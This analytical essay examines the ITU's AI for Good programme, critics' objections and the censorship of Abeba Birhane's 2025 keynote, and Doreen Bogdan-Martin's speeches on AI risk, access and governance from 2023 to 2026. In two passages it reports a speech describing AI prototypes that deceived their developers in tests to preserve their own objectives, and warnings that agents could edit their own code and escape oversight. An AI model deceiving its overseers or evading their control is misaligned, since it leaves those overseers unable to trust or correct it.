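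Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, objects to the whole approach. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute in February 2026, she argued that ending hunger or violence against women requires political will and negotiation, which technology cannot supply. She wants governments to demand sound evidence of benefits before they adopt AI. Norvig and Russell had made milder comments at the first summit. These criticisms don't rule out AI helping with parts of a problem, as the health group hoped to do, but they do put the burden of proof on the people promising benefits.

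### A talking shop?

Werner is aware of the complaint that AI for Good is mostly talk. "We are not a talk show, and we are action oriented," he said in early 2023. He points to the focus groups, a competition for start-ups and technical challenges. In one challenge, which Werner presented in slides from February 2024, competitors modelled the energy consumption of 5G networks using more than two months of data from 200 base stations. They were ranked on a live leaderboard and submitted a technical report and code at the end.

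The programme does produce things, so the stronger objection is to how it measures itself. Birhane told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that the organisers pride themselves on attendance, sponsorships and the number of apps, when a good measure would be "actual improvement of lives on the ground". The ITU's announcements support her point about attendance. Measuring changes in people's lives is much harder and slower, but the ITU has run the programme since 2017 and could have done it for a few projects.

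### Birhane's keynote

Birhane was due to give a keynote, "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism", at the summit on 8 July 2025. In Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, she writes that she had sent an abstract more than a month before the talk and her slides a week before. Two hours before the talk, ITU representatives and summit organisers told her to change it substantially or hold a fireside chat without slides.

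They went through the presentation together. She took out references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes", and removed a slide connecting Meta with illegal downloading of data. She refused to remove a slide headed "No AI for War Crimes", which carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. She told Goudarzi that the organisers wanted her to delete it or add hundreds of other logos so that it did not single out those companies. They told her to withdraw, then changed their minds about ten minutes later. She thinks another speaker's casual suggestion that she talk to the New York Times may have worried them. She gave the talk with the slide in it.

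According to Coda Story, the ITU responded that speakers are free to give their "personal viewpoints" on technology's place in society. It did not deny asking for the cuts. Birhane told Coda Story that nobody from the ITU or the summit had contacted her or apologised.

Her account is one side of a private conversation, but it is detailed, she published both versions of her slides, and the ITU did not contradict her when it easily could have. Together these are good reason to believe that the organisers demanded the cuts. It is less certain who ordered them and why. Birhane does not name Werner, and she offers no evidence that a sponsor intervened. Concern for the companies would explain the objection to the logos, but hardly the removal of "Palestine" and "Israel", which looks more like a UN agency's fear of offending member states. Either motive is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI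 is too important to leave to the experts, especially since the organisers had invited Birhane as an expert and then cut her material.

### Who defines "good"

Birhane also counted 82 speakers on the main stage that year, of whom 37 came from industry, five from universities and three from civil society. The count covers only one stage at one summit and does not show what the speakers said. The organisers had also invited other prominent critics of the industry, and ITU advertised Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the speakers. Even so, three civil society speakers out of 82 is very few for a programme that promises everyone a voice.

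Money is part of the explanation. PwC was the only corporate sponsor that the organisers thanked in 2017, but later sponsors have included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Huawei and ZTE, and fundraising is one of Werner's duties. GZERO Media made its 2025 and 2026 summit interviews with him in partnership with Microsoft. None of this shows that a sponsor bought a decision. Werner defends the ITU's structure on the grounds that it is the only UN agency with both public and private members, which brings more kinds of people into the discussion. It also means that companies take part as members and sponsors, while their critics mostly depend on an invitation.

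The dispute resumed in July 2026, when the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission. According to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), its more than 40 members include heads of state, senior UN figures and executives of companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia, ZTE and Amazon, but nobody from civil society or universities. Signatories of an open letter to Bogdan-Martin objected that states and companies alone should not shape AI governance. Giulio Coppi of Access Now, a digital rights group, said that the summit had spent the week listening to industry's idea of "good", and his organisation planned a rival meeting called "Not AI for Good". The commission cannot make rules, and civil society groups did attend the wider event, so their exclusion matters less than it would if the commission were a regulator. But a body set up to advise on trust and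 access has little excuse for leaving out the people most likely to notice when AI fails someone.

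## Doreen Bogdan-Martin on AI risk, access and governance, 2023–2026

Doreen Bogdan-Martin became ITU Secretary-General in January 2023, moving from the ITU's Development Bureau, which helps poorer countries get online. She still treats AI largely as a question of who gets to use it.

### After ChatGPT, 2023–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT about a month before Bogdan-Martin took office. She sounded more alarmed in her keynote at the July 2023 AI for Good summit than in any of her other speeches on AI. According to ITU's text of the keynote, she said that the prospect of machines smarter than people had come much closer than anyone expected, "including those behind the technology". She asked whether to pause "giant AI experiments", whether people would control AI more than it controls them, and whether it would help humanity or destroy it. She said these questions had no answers yet.

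Before asking these questions, Bogdan-Martin had described three possible futures for 2030. In the best, AI helps to cure diseases, raise crop yields and meet the Sustainable Development Goals. In another, millions of jobs are at risk, disinformation spreads, AI industries damage the environment and unchecked development leads to unrest. In the third, AI brings breakthroughs, but rich countries keep most of the benefits. Governance makes the difference, because the best future is the only one in which countries agree in time on ambitious rules that include everyone. None includes the destruction or loss of control she went on to ask about. She called for concrete proposals on regulation but made none herself.

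By spring 2024 the European Union, China, the United States and others had produced their own AI rules or policies. In *AI for Good Virtual Media Roundtable* (2024), her remarks to journalists that April, Bogdan-Martin said these efforts shared a belief in technical standards, which she called a "prerequisite" for guardrails. She argued that without standards there would be no trust, and that without trust AI's risks were more likely to outweigh its benefits. This argument is sensible but incomplete. Even if a standard specifies how to mark AI-generated videos, for example, somebody still has to require companies to mark them.

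The ITU held its first AI Governance Day on 29 May 2024, the day before the summit opened. In her keynote, *AI for Good Global Summit 2024*, Bogdan-Martin warned that governments were writing rules separately and that many developing countries had no part in any of these efforts. She also worried about cybersecurity, young people's mental health, and deepfakes in a year of many elections. She said generative AI had brought the world a step closer to human-level AI, but did not mention extinction or loss of control.

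### Haste or extinction?

A year later, in her keynote on 8 July, she said that "AI eliminating the human race" was a smaller risk than the race to put AI everywhere without understanding what it would mean for people and the planet, according to Digital Watch's unofficial transcript, *We are the AI Generation* (2025). She warned that people could mistake a language model's words for real meaning, become emotionally dependent on it, or let it make important decisions. She said the thought of leaving the most vulnerable further behind kept her up at night.

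There is a good case for this ranking. Hasty deployment is already doing harm. Her example was an app for diagnosing sick livestock in West Africa. The developers had trained it on foreign breeds, so it kept misdiagnosing animals and farmers stopped using it. Governments can find and correct failures like this, and the ITU can help with training and testing standards, but it cannot stop a company from building a dangerous model. Haste also makes the worst outcomes more likely, because a system that nobody understands can do more damage once a hospital or a bank depends on it.

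But "biggest" can mean most likely or most serious. Careless deployment is already happening, so it is more likely than extinction. Extinction is permanent, so even a small chance of it could matter more than a lot of repairable harm. Bogdan-Martin did not estimate either risk or explain how she compared them. She also undercut her own ranking a minute later, when she described AI prototypes that had deceived their developers in tests to preserve their own objectives. She called this "a chilling reminder" of the stakes if people build systems they can't fully control.

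The UN's scientific panel on AI has since made her ranking harder to defend. In June 2026 it warned that AI could cause "catastrophic harm" whether or not people misuse it, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The panel also argued that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. That is a problem for any approach that starts from the harms people can already see. Her ranking is a reasonable guide to what the ITU should work on, but she gave little reason to accept it as a judgement about which danger is worst.

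### Agents and control, 2026

Bogdan-Martin did not repeat the ranking in her next summit keynote, *Together for AI for Good* (2026). She began with electricity use (which she said was on track to more than double by 2030), disrupted jobs and growing divides. She then turned to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people with some independence. She said agents might soon edit their own code and build other agents with little or no human oversight, and that some people warned the next AI system could be the last that humanity could control.

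Bogdan-Martin answered that people have agency too, and should decide "whether, when, and how AI acts on our behalf". She said technology has agency only if humans give it. That is hard to reconcile with AI agents that build other agents unsupervised. Teachers and doctors can refuse to hand a decision to a machine, but they have no say in how a company trains its next model. She was more direct in an interview with GZERO Media at the same summit, saying that "the warnings around artificial intelligence are real", as were the opportunities.

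Bogdan-Martin raised extinction or loss of control as a danger in three of nine speeches she gave between July 2023 and July 2026: the summit keynotes of 2023, 2025 and 2026. She discussed unequal access in all four summit keynotes, jobs and the environment in three each, and disinformation in two.

### Connectivity, skills and a seat at the table

Bogdan-Martin's argument about inclusion starts from the fact that people without the internet cannot use AI. She says those who get online need the skills to use it and to question its output, and their governments need a say in the rules for AI.

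At the AI Governance Dialogue on 10 July 2025, an ITU policy meeting co-chaired by officials from the United Arab Emirates and France, she argued for giving countries a say in the rules. In Digital Watch's *AI Governance Dialogue* (2025), also an unofficial transcript, she says that more than 100 countries have no meaningful voice in global discussions of AI governance. She argued that countries could not be expected to apply safeguards that they had no part in designing and that did not suit local conditions. The argument is practical as well as moral, because an international rule does little good if most governments cannot or will not apply it.

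In her best example, from 2026, a pregnant woman who asks a chatbot in English about swollen legs will probably get a warning about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication, but one who asks in Kiswahili might be told not to worry, because AI systems often perform worse in languages with less training data. Israel Adegoke, an engineer in Lagos, built a Kiswahili speech recognition system that runs offline on cheap devices, and won a competition run by the ITU and Zindi. The example also complicates her argument, because the Kiswahili speaker is already connected and still gets bad advice.

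Representation also has limits, because a vote in Geneva does not change how computing power is distributed. Bogdan-Martin often says that only 32 countries have significant computing power for AI. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN panel estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. At the 2026 summit someone asked Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, how the UN could offer poorer countries more than "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker reported.

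Bogdan-Martin's often-cited statistic on how many countries lack an AI policy should be read with care. In April 2024 she said that 15 per cent of the states that answered an ITU survey had an AI policy. In July 2025 she told the summit that 85 per cent of respondents had no policy or strategy, but later that month she told a reporter that "85 percent of countries" had none. The survey covers only the countries that answered it, and the figure had hardly changed in more than a year, although governments were writing policies quickly during that time. Many countries surely lack a policy, but the survey does not show that 85 per cent of all countries did in mid-2025.

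The organisers of the UN's 2026 talks on AI received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. Bogdan-Martin puts access and skills first, so her priorities are close to those of the governments that elect her. Those governments may well know what their countries need, but their disagreement with other groups matters for an agency that says it wants to hear from everyone.

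### How many people are offline?

Bogdan-Martin cites the number of people offline in nearly all her main speeches. She put it at 2.7 billion in July 2023, 2.6 billion in May 2024 and July 2025, and 2.2 billion in July 2026. In November 2026 she said it was about 2 billion, according to a Chinese-language report from Doha, *国际电联秘书长呼吁共建普惠性数字未来* (汪, 2026).

Part of the fall is real, since more people have come online. But the figure fell by only 100 million between the 2023 and 2025 summits, then by 400 million in a single year. New users alone are unlikely to explain such a sudden change, and the ITU probably also revised its estimates of earlier years. In *WSIS Forum 2026*, Bogdan-Martin said that 74 per cent of the world's people had used the internet in 2025, which fits the 2.2 billion figure, but she did not explain the drop. The 2 billion in November may be a newer estimate or just a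 round number. The series is therefore poor evidence of how fast the ITU and its members are connecting people.

Bogdan-Martin named cost, a lack of relevant content and weak digital skills as the main remaining barriers, and put the financing gap at $2.8 trillion. Two days later ITU announced that an appeal it runs had passed its target of $100 billion in pledges. If paid in full, those pledges would cover less than 4 per cent of the gap.

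### A global approach, and a government that rejects one

In July 2025 Bogdan-Martin told the news agency AFP that the world urgently needed "a global approach" to regulating AI (*Urgent need for 'global approach' on AI regulation*, 2025). President Donald Trump had just announced a plan to remove regulations that might slow American AI companies. Asked whether this worried her, she said she was "still trying to digest" it. She said there were European, Chinese and now American approaches, and that they needed "to dialogue". She added that the world still had to work out "how much regulation, how little regulation, is needed".

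So Bogdan-Martin's global approach was looser than a common set of rules. In 2023 the best future she described had depended on "enacting global governance frameworks", and in a 2024 article for Computer Weekly she had hoped to move towards "global agreement". In the 2025 interview she asked only that countries with competing approaches talk to one another. This was more realistic, but it left open what countries should do if they talked and still disagreed.

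The White House adviser Michael Kratsios set out the US position at the AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI" and objecting to "bureaucracies and centralized control", AFP (2026) reported. In a speech there the day before, *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Bogdan-Martin asked leaders for standards, skills and practical solutions, and warned that the digital divide must not become an AI divide. In June a State Department official, Jacob Helberg, told governments to approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

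The same administration backed her for a second term. Neenan (2026), in *Bogdan-Martin Re-Elected to Lead ITU*, called her "the U.S.'s preferred candidate". The two positions can be reconciled because the ITU coordinates radio frequencies and satellites, which matter a great deal to Washington whatever it thinks of AI governance. Her AI proposals also consist of talks, training and voluntary standards, which would not restrict American companies.

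Still, the support has made her position awkward. Critics doubted Zhao's neutrality because he praised Chinese policy, and by the same standard her reluctance to comment on American policy deserves some scrutiny. Her case is milder because the head of a UN agency has good reason not to criticise a member state days after it publishes a plan. But she passed up a chance to say that a global approach to AI would need the country with most of the computing power.

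### What the new bodies can decide

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which UN member states created, met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. In her opening remarks, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Bogdan-Martin said the ITU and UNESCO had coordinated the joint secretariat. States discussed AI's opportunities, the AI divide, safety, and human rights and oversight. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

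The Dialogue can bring disagreements into the open and give smaller countries a hearing, but it cannot bind anyone. It meets again in New York in May 2027 and so far has no mandate to meet after that. Tomas Lamanauskas, Bogdan-Martin's deputy, was franker than she has been about what to expect. Stokel-Walker reports that he told a panel that week that binding global rules were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

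The AI for Good Global Commission has even less formal power. It can advise and persuade, and its members can make commitments for their own countries or companies. Its co-chairs are President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. Bogdan-Martin is permanent vice-chair, and the ITU provides the staff. Neither the US nor the Chinese government belongs to it. The ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* gives the commission's purpose as finding "practical pathways" to more trust, responsible innovation and human capability. The commission's subjects include the concentration of computing power and the effect of generative AI on young people's judgement. The ITU modelled it on a broadband commission it set up with UNESCO in 2010. A quarter of the world's people are still offline after more than 15 years of the broadband commission's work.

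The initiative on AI agents is closer to what the ITU does well. Telephone numbers and the digital certificates that computers use to identify each other came from ITU standards, but no equivalent exists for agents that buy goods or move money. In July 2026 the agency announced a focus group to develop common definitions, designs for identity systems, ways to test agents' security and a plan for future standards (ITU, 2026). One of the group's co-chairs is Amir Banifatemi, who helped organise the first AI for Good summit. The group planned to meet in Paris in November 2026 and in Geneva the following January.

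It reports to the ITU's study group on security. Companies often adopt voluntary standards when their products have to work with other companies' products, so this work could have more practical effect than either the Dialogue or the commission. But identifying agents solves only part of the problem, because a bank could know whose agent had emptied an account and still be unable to get the money back. The group also plans to work on whether agents behave reliably, which is much harder to standardise.

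The ITU official Bilel Jamoussi said the United States had approved the group's creation but had not joined it by July, according to 留白 (2026) in *国际会议时间变了，“过去迁就美国，现在方便中国*. He hoped the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic would take part later. Washington evidently does not treat every international AI standard as global governance. But without the companies that build the leading agents, the group could write a standard that suits its members and that the most widely used agents do not follow.

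### What the members agreed in Doha

Bogdan-Martin opened the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha on 9 November 2026. She asked delegates to help countries cope with technologies advancing faster than institutions can adapt, according to Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026). Over the next three weeks, the delegates re-elected her and set the ITU's priorities for the following four years.

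On AI, the members agreed to promote its "secure and interoperable use", support international standards and good practice for more efficient and resilient networks, and help developing countries build skills (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). They also backed the use of AI in "smart" cities and villages, and agreed to consider the risks and opportunities of new technologies in their work to protect children online.

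These priorities are close to the 2022 text of Resolution 214. The list of outcomes is a summary, so it does not show whether members amended the resolution itself. The list contains no commitment on job losses, keeping AI under human control or binding rules for AI, and it does not mention AI agents, the subject of Bogdan-Martin's keynote four months earlier.
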